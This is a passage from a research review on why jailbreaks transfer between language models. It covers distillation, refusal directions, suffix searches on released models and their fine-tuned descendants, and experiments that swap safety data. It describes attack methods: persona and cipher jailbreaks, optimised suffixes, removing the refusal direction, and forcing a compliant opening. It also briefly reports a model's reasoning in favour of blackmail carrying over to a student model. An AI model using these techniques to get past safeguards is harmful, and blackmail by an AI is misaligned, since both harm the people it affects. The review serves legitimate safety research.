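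The conference version adds that jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. According to the paper, this is because jailbreaks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. A simpler explanation also fits the result, which is that more models can play a character than can decode a cipher. Developers may also have left similar gaps in their training against role play. To choose between these explanations, researchers could first check which models can decode harmless requests in the same cipher, then compare transfer only among those models.

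### Training on another model's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues next tried to make two models more similar by distilling a teacher from one family into a student from another. Two of the students were Qwen models: Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, and Qwen 2.5 7B from Llama 3.1 8B. In the third pair, Qwen 2.5 7B was the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B the student.

In each case, the researchers collected the teacher's answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca and fine-tuned the student to reproduce them. Because earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, they also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, ten for each of 512 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. They never asked the teacher a harmful question, so an attacker could imitate a commercial model the same way without sending it any suspicious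 requests.

Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours the two models had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity come from the same dataset as the training instructions, so the rise might be smaller on text the student had not been trained on.

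Distilling one model into another from the same family hardly changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity limits how similar distillation can make it to another model. They also note that smaller models in a family often already come from a larger one or share its training data.

The researchers then took all the StrongREJECT prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher, repeating this for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Transfer to the teacher rose in all three pairs at every threshold. The 2025 paper shows the size of these gains only in charts.

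They also built new attacks on the students before and after distillation. They removed the refusal direction from a student's activations so that it would answer a harmful request, then searched for a suffix that made the unaltered student give the same answer. In every comparison, suffixes from the distilled students worked better on the teachers than suffixes from the students before distillation. This supports the imitation idea more than the result from Meade and colleagues, whose copy of Llama 2 7B Chat produced suffixes that barely worked on its teacher. The results may differ because the targets here were easier to break.

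### A student that is harder to break

This measure of transfer covers only prompts that are strong on the student, and fine-tuning changes which prompts those are. The measure can therefore rise without the student becoming more like its teacher.

As an invented example, suppose that 40 prompts are strong on the student before distillation and 20 of them break the teacher, so transfer is 50%. The extra refusals then make the student harder to break, and only 20 prompts are still strong on it. If these are mostly the best jailbreaks, perhaps 15 of them break the teacher, and transfer rises to 75%. Yet no prompt has become more effective against the teacher, and the student need not have learned anything from the teacher. If distillation instead made the student easier to break, weaker prompts would enter the set and lower transfer, so the bias could go either way.

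This objection applies less to the new suffixes, because the search produces different prompts for each student. But for this test the researchers used the best of several saved versions (checkpoints) of the student from each distillation run. The original student had only one version, so the comparison probably favours distillation a little.

The transfer curves also don't follow the similarity curves closely, although the two should rise together if similarity caused transfer. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They may be right, but the experiment then shows only that distillation changed both similarity and transfer, not that one caused the other.

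A useful check would be to fine-tune the same student on an unrelated model's answers to the same instructions, with the same refusals mixed in, and then test the student's jailbreaks on the original teacher. If transfer rose just as much, imitating that particular teacher would not explain the increase.

### What a harmless answer can carry

If the rise survives that check, Angell and colleagues would have good evidence that a student can come to share jailbreaks with a teacher without copying any of its refusals. That would count against a narrow version of the shared-safety-training explanation, in which two models share jailbreaks only if they learned from the same refusals.

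This doesn't show that pretraining is responsible, because even a chat model's answer to a request for a bread recipe is a product of post-training. Post-training taught the model how to open an answer, how closely to follow formatting instructions, and how readily to go along with an odd request. Wei and colleagues' competing objectives depend on these habits. A student that learns to follow formatting instructions as strictly as its teacher may also become vulnerable to the same demand to begin with "Absolutely! Here's". Safety training may also leave traces in harmless answers, such as warnings or a cautious tone. By copying harmless answers, the student would pick up these effects of the teacher's post-training without being shown a refusal.

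Fine-tuning can also change the student's own refusals in ways that the added examples don't prevent. Those examples are all refusals of plain harmful requests, which a model could keep refusing even if it lost its resistance to AIM. Zhang, Liu and colleagues distilled refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini into three open models to protect them against jailbreaks in several languages, but the students became less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). If training on refusals can have this effect, a mixture that is over 90% harmless answers could easily change which jailbreaks work.

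A control with two teachers that differ only in their safety data would settle the matter. Both would start from the same base model and receive the same training in ordinary helpful answers, but they would learn different refusals, so that some jailbreaks work on only one of them. The researchers would then train one copy of an unrelated student on each teacher's harmless answers.

If each student's jailbreaks transferred best to its own teacher, the harmless answers must have carried some effect of the safety data. If both students' jailbreaks transferred equally well to both teachers, and better than the original student's, the gain must come from something the teachers share, which could be the base model or helpfulness training. A second pair of teachers, with different base models but identical post-training, could separate those two possibilities.

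Until someone runs such a control, the 2025 paper's conclusion that transfer is "not merely" a failure of safety training is easier to defend than the conference abstract's claim that transfer results from representations *rather than* from safety training. The 2025 conclusion is plausible on this evidence. The abstract's claim assumes that representations and safety training are separate causes, but safety training may help shape the representations.

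### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Other research on distillation seems at first to contradict this result. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In one experiment, they told the teacher it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen 2.5 7B.

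The effect mainly appears when the teacher and student start from the same base model. This is probably because the change in the teacher's weights that produces a trait also slightly alters its output on unrelated prompts. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those alterations most easily by making the same change, so it acquires the trait too. A model with different weights would have to change in some other way to match the same outputs, and that change would be unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues showed the effect even in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits although it was trained on neither images of digits nor the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

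Angell and colleagues' three pairs each contain models from different families, so subliminal learning probably can't explain their result. The findings are compatible because a string of numbers and an answer to an instruction carry different kinds of information. The student can learn about cats from the numbers only if its weights respond as the teacher's did. But it can learn an answer's visible features, such as tone, structure and readiness to comply, whatever weights it started with.

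The forum post *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* describes an example of this second route. It fine-tuned one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on the responses of Google's Gemma 4 31B to 20,000 prompts, using a teacher from another family to rule out subliminal learning. Gemma's reasoning in favour of blackmail still carried over to the student in a test scenario. This is a single informal experiment on a different trait, but it shows that an unwanted behaviour can spread between models that don't share a base model.

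The comparison also makes it less likely that pretraining explains Angell and colleagues' result. If the hidden route works poorly between model families, their student models probably learned from something visible in the teacher's answers, whose style came from post-training.

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, the hidden route may operate in even fewer cases. This would not affect the argument about visible habits, because any form of fine-tuning can teach them.

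### Attacks that skip the text

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on the input, such as a jailbreak written in words, from attacks on the representation, which alter the numbers inside the network. They found that representation attacks usually fail on other models. If jailbreaks transfer because models have similar representations, we might have expected these attacks to transfer especially well.

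They explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into an internal vector *φ(x)* and outputs *w · φ(x)*, where *w* is a fixed weight vector. A second network replaces *φ(x)* with *Q⁻¹φ(x)* and *w* with *Qᵀw*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs identically.

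Suppose an attacker adds a vector *δ* to the internal vector. This changes the first network's output by *w · δ* and the second's by *w · Qδ*, which are usually different. For example, in two dimensions, let *w* be (1, 0) and let *Q* be a quarter turn. The most effective attack of length 1 on the first network is *δ* = (1, 0), which changes its output by 1. In the second network, the quarter turn makes this (0, 1), so the output doesn't change.

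Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which makes a lucky match much less likely. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the attack's effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√*H*, or about 1.6% for Llama 3 8B's vectors of 4,096 numbers. Half the time, the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

The same example shows a limit of neighbour similarity. If *Q* is a rotation, it leaves all distances unchanged, so the two networks would get a perfect score of 1, but the attack on representations still fails. If *Q* stretches some directions more than others, it can change which points are neighbours and lower the score, while attacks on the input still transfer perfectly. The transfer of a jailbreak written in words depends on two models responding to text in the same way. Similar neighbours are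 a sign of this, but transfer doesn't require them or happen because of them, which may help explain the dissimilar pairs with strong transfer.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed the images transferred well between classifiers, but attacks that changed the internal activations mostly did not, apart from occasional success at the first layer attacked. Separate training runs on the same data had evidently produced classifiers that behaved similarly but used different internal coordinates.

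For language models, they used soft prompts, sequences of vectors that an attacker feeds into the model in place of words. They optimised 80 such vectors on one model and tried them on others with the same vector length. The attacks rarely worked on an independently developed model, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one three-billion-parameter Llama (the starting model and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets). Activations from two of these versions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

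On a second measure, which, like neighbour overlap, ignores rotation, some independent models scored as high as 0.99. Their representations had nearly the same structure but not the same coordinates, and soft prompts still mostly failed to transfer between them. The attacks also varied a lot in how well they worked on the models they were made for, which weakens this evidence.

The work grew out of a puzzling result about models that accept images. In a typical vision-language model, one network encodes the picture, and a projector converts the result into vectors that a language model can process alongside text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported that an altered image could reliably jailbreak the model it was made for, but didn't work on others unless they were "highly similar". Even then, transfer was only partial, though attacking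 several highly similar models at once improved it.

Gupta and colleagues think an image acts like an attack on representations, because each projector turns pictures into vectors in its own way. They found no pair of vision-language models with similar representations just after the projector. The attack did transfer when they bypassed the projector and optimised the attack directly on the vectors that normally come out of it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, calls geometric alignment between representations "the deciding mechanism". It contrasts images with text, which it says enters every model through a shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). But Llama and Qwen use different tokenizers, so it is more accurate to say that they share the text itself.

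The researchers also optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger to models built on the same language model as the source, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference. Models built on the same language model share its pretraining data, its pretraining run and any post-training it had before it was connected to a vision component, so any of these could explain the transfer.

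## Base models, chat models and their fine-tuned descendants

Another way to look for the source of a shared weakness is to follow one model through its training. A chat model has the same pretraining data and run as its base model and differs only in post-training. Other developers may then fine-tune the chat model to make descendants. If a jailbreak exploits a weakness already present in the base model, every chat model built on that base may share it, regardless of which refusals its developer chose.

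Researchers have compared chat models with their base models and their descendants, but neither comparison has separated the effect of shared pretraining data from that of shared safety training. Base models hardly refuse anything, so it is unclear what it would mean to jailbreak one. In the main experiment on descendants, the models inherited both their pretraining and their safety training.

### Breaking a model that does not refuse

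In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and its chat version to 0%. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. If the Gemma base model answers 85% of the requests after an attacker adds a jailbreak template, the template has had no effect, because the model answers about as many without it.

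A base model that fails to answer a question hasn't necessarily refused. It continues text, so it may follow the question with more questions or repeat itself. Automatic scoring can also mistake degenerate text for compliance. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) gives Falcon3-7B-Base an unsafe rate of 73% before any intervention, but warns that much of this output is degenerate.

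Researchers can measure how much an attack changes compliance, using the same prompt format for both models. The format matters because a base model is much more likely to answer a question laid out as "Question" and "Answer" than one that stands alone. Researchers can also measure the probability that the response opens with a refusal such as "I cannot". Calculating this from the model's token probabilities lets them detect a change even when the model almost never refuses. The figures below are invented.

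| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 70% | 2% |
| Harmful answers with a role-play template | 72% | 60% |
| Probability of a refusal opening, plain requests | 4% | 98% |
| Probability of a refusal opening with the template | 1% | 40% |

The template has almost no effect on how often the base model gives harmful answers, but that rate had little room to rise. Refusal openings are a more informative measure. The template cuts the odds that a response opens with a refusal by a factor of about 4 in the base model and about 74 in the chat model, so the effect is already present in the base model, though much weaker.

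One template is weak evidence, but with a few hundred prompts, researchers could check whether the prompts that most reduce refusal openings in the base model also jailbreak the chat model. They would then need a base model from another pretraining run to tell whether the pattern comes from the corpus or from that one run. Refusal openings are also an imperfect sign of refusal, because a base model might begin a story with "I cannot".

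Some researchers test base models directly. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 9.89% for an ordinary base model on the JB-Completions test. Two base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety scored 2.92% and 1.01%. Changing the pretraining text can therefore lower the rate of harmful output before any safety fine-tuning. But these average rates don't show whether two base models fail on the same prompts.

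### The first few words of an answer

Qi and colleagues also found that a base model behaves much like a safe chat model if its answer starts with a refusal. They made the base models start each answer with a fixed phrase and then write the rest. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
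| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Qi and colleagues explain that text that starts with a refusal seldom goes on to help, and that a model should learn this pattern in pretraining. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start with a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a later Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

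To see where post-training had changed the models, the researchers paired each instruction with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each token of that answer, they used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the base and chat models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When they started a chat model's reply with the first few tokens of the harmful answer, its rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

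Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't usually start helping with a crime and then refuse. Preference optimisation on the model's own responses has a similar gap, because a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalise.

Two developers could therefore give their models the same weakness by using standard methods, even if they shared no refusal examples. The usual suffix search exploits this weakness by looking for a string that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. Shared safety training could thus explain why a jailbreak transfers, even without shared safety data. Pretraining also contributes, since it taught both models to continue from an agreeable opening.

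This weakness helps explain why almost any two chat models share some jailbreaks, but it is too common to explain why some pairs share more than others. Whether a template gets a compliant opening from a model depends on how strongly that model tends to refuse the prompt, and shallow training alone doesn't make two models alike in that respect.

The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train against the problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several attacks. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Training on written reasoning about whether a request is safe produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. Architecture separately affected how refusal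 worked inside the model. So if two developers both train their models to reason about safety, the models might become alike in a way that the 2024 results would not predict.

### Does refusal exist before post-training?

Researchers can also compare base and chat models through the refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they subtracted from every activation vector its component along that direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

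Arditi and colleagues also looked for each chat model's direction in its base model. In the four base models they examined, the direction was already active on harmful instructions, although the models didn't refuse them. The researchers concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes something the model learned in pretraining. They acknowledged that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

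*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) supports the idea of repurposing in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained models on artificial copying tasks, then taught them to refuse one. Refusal ended up in the components that had mattered most after pretraining, and these differed between models that had seen the tasks in different proportions.

Two studies of Ai2's OLMo models, which have public checkpoints from each stage of training, suggest that post-training matters more. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from its base version through SFT and the later stages. The base model barely refused, and removing its supposed refusal direction had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the test prompts, and removing the direction made it refuse less. The direction changed little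 in later stages, but removing it had a larger effect.

The base model's result was almost inevitable, because removing a direction can't reduce refusals that a model doesn't make. It shows that the base model had no working refusal mechanism, but the model could still have had a representation of harm that SFT built on. Labunets also notes that the published checkpoints differ in data, objectives and training history, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

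Labunets has better evidence on how training examples shape the direction. Suppose every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, *r*. For one example, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final activations is

*g* = −*w_r* + *Wp*

where *w_r* is the output vector for *r*, and *Wp* is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the activations against the gradient, so roughly towards *w_r*. If all the refusals start with "I", this push is the same for every harmful prompt. If they start in 16 different ways, the pushes are more spread out.

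Labunets tested this by fine-tuning the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. Training continued until each version refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the changes in activations were less concentrated, and removing a single direction undid fewer refusals. The safety data can therefore change the structure of the refusal mechanism even when the model and the prompts stay the same. But the starting model could already refuse, so this doesn't show how a base model first learns to refuse.

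*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the refusal direction in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chat model with a direction in the base model, calculated from the same contrast that defines refusal in the chat model. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.155, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The resemblance is weak but greater than chance, since 95% of comparison directions with a similar spread scored below 0.070. Across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base direction settled into its final form without getting closer to the chat model's refusal direction.

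Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is mostly created in post-training. He contrasts it with directions that separate moral from neutral text, which reached a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretrained form, but that figure compares stages within pretraining. The comparable figure for moral content, from the base model to the chat model, is 0.757. This is still far above the 0.155 for refusal, so the fairer comparison also supports his conclusion.

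### How both findings could be true

Arditi and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts stand out along the chat model's refusal direction in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the base model's own direction points the same way. The answers can differ. Suppose, for example, that the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the base model are 20 units apart, and that the line between them has a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Along that direction, the averages are 20 × 0.155 = 3.1 units apart. If individual prompts vary along it with a standard deviation of 1, the two groups hardly overlap, so the chat model's direction separates them even though the two directions are nearly at right angles.

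The two accounts are also compatible if models recognise harm and decide to refuse in separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes work in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different points in the prompt. After some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo 3 also suggest that the two steps are separate. He swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping a single direction for harm changed refusal about as much as swapping the whole set of moral directions, but the model's moral judgments depended on much more of that set.

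Post-training may therefore add a new refusal decision that relies partly on an older representation of harm. It is too early to generalise, because about three-quarters of what drove refusal in OLMo 3 lay outside the moral directions. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on broader moral content than OLMo did. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B relied on harm, but its written reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply.

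### Why a shared direction does not explain transfer

Even if a harm direction passes from the base model to the chat model, that doesn't show that pretraining causes jailbreaks to transfer. The direction is an average over many prompts, while transfer depends on how each model responds to particular prompts. Suppose two chat models both refuse any request that scores above 5 along their harm direction, and a plain request scores 8 in each. The scores for the request with two templates are invented.

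| Prompt | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8 | 8 |
| Request in template A | 3 | 6 |
| Request in template B | 6 | 3 |

Both models have the direction and use it in the same way. But template A jailbreaks only model 1 and template B jailbreaks only model 2, so neither template transfers.

The direction also appears in chat models of many families, so its presence can't explain why some pairs of models share more jailbreaks than others. A chat model starts with its base model's weights, so finding the direction in both isn't independent evidence about the corpus. A second model pretrained on the same corpus might represent harm differently.

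Even if post-training builds the refusal decision from scratch, similar safety data need not be the reason that jailbreaks transfer. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request may work because neither model detects the harm, which could result from their shared pretraining data. A suffix that forces an agreeable opening may instead exploit how both models learned to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one model, but neither this result nor the push that Ball and colleagues measured shows which training stage was responsible.

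A better test would be to change how strongly a model's refusal direction responds to each prompt, then check whether this changes which prompts jailbreak the model.

### Attacks on a release and its descendants

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied whether jailbreaks found on an openly released model also work on private models fine-tuned from it. Many companies fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. An attacker who knows which model a company started from can search for jailbreaks on that model and try them on the private one.

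The researchers fine-tuned each of eight released chat models on five ordinary datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of maths problems). They used Zou and colleagues' method to search for jailbreak suffixes on each release, then tried the suffixes on all the fine-tuned variants. Suffixes transferred significantly better to variants of the release they were found on than to variants of other releases.

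The table shows jailbreak success on 100 harmful requests, averaged over each release's five variants. The last column comes from a search on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B together. This version of Vicuna also descends from Llama 2 7B.

| Release the variants came from | Search on the variant itself | Search on its release | Search on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
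| Llama 2 13B Chat | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Searching on the release succeeded against the variant between about a third and just over half as often as attacking the variant directly. These transfer rates count a suffix only if it breaks both the release and the variant, so failed searches on the release also lower them. The choice of fine-tuning data made little difference. Among the variants of Llama 2 7B Chat, success ranged from 21% to 27%, with 25% for the model trained on maths problems.

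For Llama 2 13B Chat (last column), suffixes from the 7B model and Vicuna worked on only 0.6% of requests, against 9.4% for suffixes from the 13B release. Meta presumably gave the 7B and 13B models much the same corpus and safety data, so descent from the same weights might matter more than shared data. But the 13B variants were also the hardest to attack directly, and searching for suffixes on two models at once differs from searching on one. The DeepSeek variants are an exception, since suffixes from the two Llama descendants worked slightly more often on them than suffixes from DeepSeek's own release.

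Tan and colleagues then asked whether the release's activations could predict which jailbreaks would transfer. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the release's activations for a set of jailbreak prompts, labelled by whether each prompt worked on some of the variants. They tested the probe by predicting the results on a variant left out of the training. With Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy rose through the layers and stayed at about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th. It remained high even when the omitted variant was the one trained on maths.

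How good an accuracy of 75% is depends on how many of the prompts transferred. Always guessing "no" would be right 75% of the time if a quarter of them did, but only 50% of the time if half did. That strategy would score the same at every layer, though, so the rise in accuracy with depth suggests that the probes detected a real signal.

### What the descendants inherited

Tan and colleagues describe these weaknesses as learned in pretraining. But they use "pretrained" for any model that a company releases for others to fine-tune, and all eight of their pretrained models had already been through safety training. The fine-tuned variants therefore inherited the refusals and the training in ordinary helpfulness as well as the web text and the pretraining run. Either explanation would predict that jailbreaks transfer better within a line of descent.

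The same is true of the probes, because the activations came from a model that had already learned to refuse. Tan and colleagues suggest that transferable prompts push the activations out of regions that matter for safety, and that harmless fine-tuning changes these regions little. If so, the variants may inherit the effects of safety training at least as much as those of pretraining.

The missing comparison would use the raw base model as a source. The table shows what several sources would share with variants of a released chat model.

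| Source of the suffixes | Pretraining corpus | Pretraining run | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released chat model | Same | Same | Same |
| Its raw base model | Same | Same | None |
| The base model with another developer's refusals | Same | Same | Different |
| A second run on the corpus, with the release's refusals | Same | Different | Same |

If suffixes found on the raw base model worked as well as those found on the released chat model, the pretrained weights would be enough to explain the inheritance. If they worked badly, the cause would be unclear, because a search on a model that doesn't refuse has little to overcome and may produce a weak suffix that would fail on any chat model. Teaching the base model a different set of refusals avoids this problem, because the suffixes then have to overcome actual refusals.

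Meade and colleagues came close to this with their imitation of Llama 2 7B Chat, and suffixes from the imitation barely worked on the original. Tan and colleagues' 24.4% is much higher, perhaps because the variants inherited something important from Meta's post-training. But their targets may also have been easier to break than Llama 2 7B Chat, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Researchers would need to try both sets of suffixes on the same targets to separate these explanations.

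## One base model with different safety data

In the main experiment of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang and colleagues pretrained models on 25 different corpora, three times on each, and used the same safety data to teach every model to refuse. They then correlated the models' vulnerability profiles, correcting for the noise that comes from sampling only a few responses per prompt. Even models with different corpora correlated at 0.779 on average, but the shared safety data alone might explain why they broke on similar prompts. To check, the researchers taught some of the same base models to refuse using other public data.

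Copies of one base model trained on different safety data correlated at only 0.558, while models from separate pretraining runs with the same safety data correlated at 0.814. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between two models by the same amount under either set of safety data, and that comparison alone would make the safety data look unimportant.

### Replacing 110,800 rows

The original models followed Tülu 3, whose SFT mixture has 866,138 rows in the version used here, including 110,800 rows of safety data. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety rows with the same number of rows from five other public datasets.

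| Removed | Rows | Added | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,621 |
| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v2 | 38,194 |
| CoCoNot | 10,835 | BeaverTails | 10,187 |
| | | Llama-Nemotron, safety subset | 9,064 |
| | | HH-RLHF, harmless split | 8,734 |

Both sets contain 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. Tülu 3's set also contains 225 harmful answers and refusals of 10,087 harmless prompts, which the replacement lacks. The researchers left the other 755,338 SFT rows and the DPO stage unchanged.

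Keeping DPO makes the comparison cleaner, but it also exposes the new models to some of the old safety data. Although no source in the DPO mixture is labeled as safety data, about 4% of its 378,301 preference pairs have prompts that match or largely overlap with those in the removed rows.

The researchers post-trained 12 models this way. Six were pretrained on the main corpus, a filtered collection of web pages called DCLM-Baseline (three pretraining runs with two post-training seeds each). The other six were pretrained on two mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and another corpus, Dolma, with three models per mixture.

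They expected the new models to refuse jailbreak prompts less often, but the average non-refusal rate fell from 0.49 to 0.25 on the main corpus, from 0.523 to 0.364 on the mixture with 75% Dolma, and from 0.521 to 0.382 on the even mixture.

The true fall may be smaller, because these rates come from WildGuard, a classifier that often misses refusals. When the researchers checked its labels by hand across all 25 corpora, only about 53% of the responses it had counted as non-refusals were correctly labelled. For the main-corpus models with the new safety data, the figure was 76%. With these corrections, the rate would fall from about 0.26 to about 0.2, instead of from 0.49 to 0.25. However, the check on the original main-corpus models alone gave 75%, which would put the starting rate nearer 0.37. That check covered ten responses, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

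One possible reason for the fall is that Tülu 3's data teaches models to answer harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. Without such examples, a model may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this side effect in two models fine-tuned on adversarial safety data alone. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on these harmless prompts rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 14–22% to 90–94%. Successful attacks on both models fell sharply. If the same thing happened in the swap, the new models should also refuse more harmless prompts of this kind.

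### Why the advantage of sharing a run stayed the same

With the new safety data, two copies of the model from one pretraining run correlated at 0.966, and models from separate runs on the same corpus correlated at 0.788. Sharing a run therefore added 0.178 to the correlation, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and post-training seeds with Tülu 3's data.

So the pretraining run matters beyond Tülu 3's refusals. But we can't tell from these pairs how much the safety data affects which prompts break a model, because both models in each pair had the same safety data. Suppose every model trained on the first set broke only on role-play prompts and every model trained on the second broke only on encoded ones. Within each set, copies of one run could still correlate at about 0.97 and separate runs at about 0.79, even though no jailbreak would transfer between the two sets of models.

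### The same pretraining run with different refusals

To measure the effect of the safety data, we need to compare models trained on the first set with models trained on the second. Chang and colleagues also report this comparison. The table also shows their results for models that share safety data. It has a separate column for each source of jailbreak prompts, the WildJailbreak collection and attack templates from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

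| What the two models share | All 3,212 prompts | WildJailbreak (2,000) | HarmBench templates (1,212) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Corpus and safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Safety data | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.741 |
| Pretraining run | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Corpus | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Models from the same run also share its corpus. The first three rows use Tülu 3's safety data. The third row averages over all 25 corpora, and the other rows use only the main corpus.

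Across all the prompts, changing the safety data while keeping the run lowered the correlation by 0.43, compared with 0.17 for changing the run while keeping the safety data. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that copies of one run would correlate above 0.811, the average for separate runs on one corpus, even with different safety data. The result was far below that, and they now limit their claim about the importance of the run to models with the same post-training. The two Dolma mixtures gave similar results, 0.553 and 0.578.

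The third and fifth rows are the most useful for comparing shared pretraining data with shared safety training, because neither involves a shared run. Models that shared safety data but no corpus correlated at 0.779, compared with 0.470 for models that shared a corpus but not their SFT safety data. On these prompts, sharing safety data made models much more alike than sharing a corpus did.

Sharing a run raised the correlation between two models by 0.171 when they also shared safety data, but by only 0.088 when they didn't, so the effects don't simply add up. It is also unclear whether sharing a corpus adds anything once the safety data differs. Answering that requires the correlation between models that share neither corpus nor safety data, which the researchers' table doesn't include. They had the models to calculate it, and they have released judge labels for each prompt, so anyone could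 add it if the release covers the models with the new safety data.

Part of the drop could come from the lower non-refusal rates rather than from a change in which prompts work best. Suppose a model answers four prompts at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and better safety data reduces these to 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. No prompt has overtaken another, yet the correlation between the two profiles is only 0.77. Comparing the prompts' rankings as well as their rates would show how much of the drop this effect explains.

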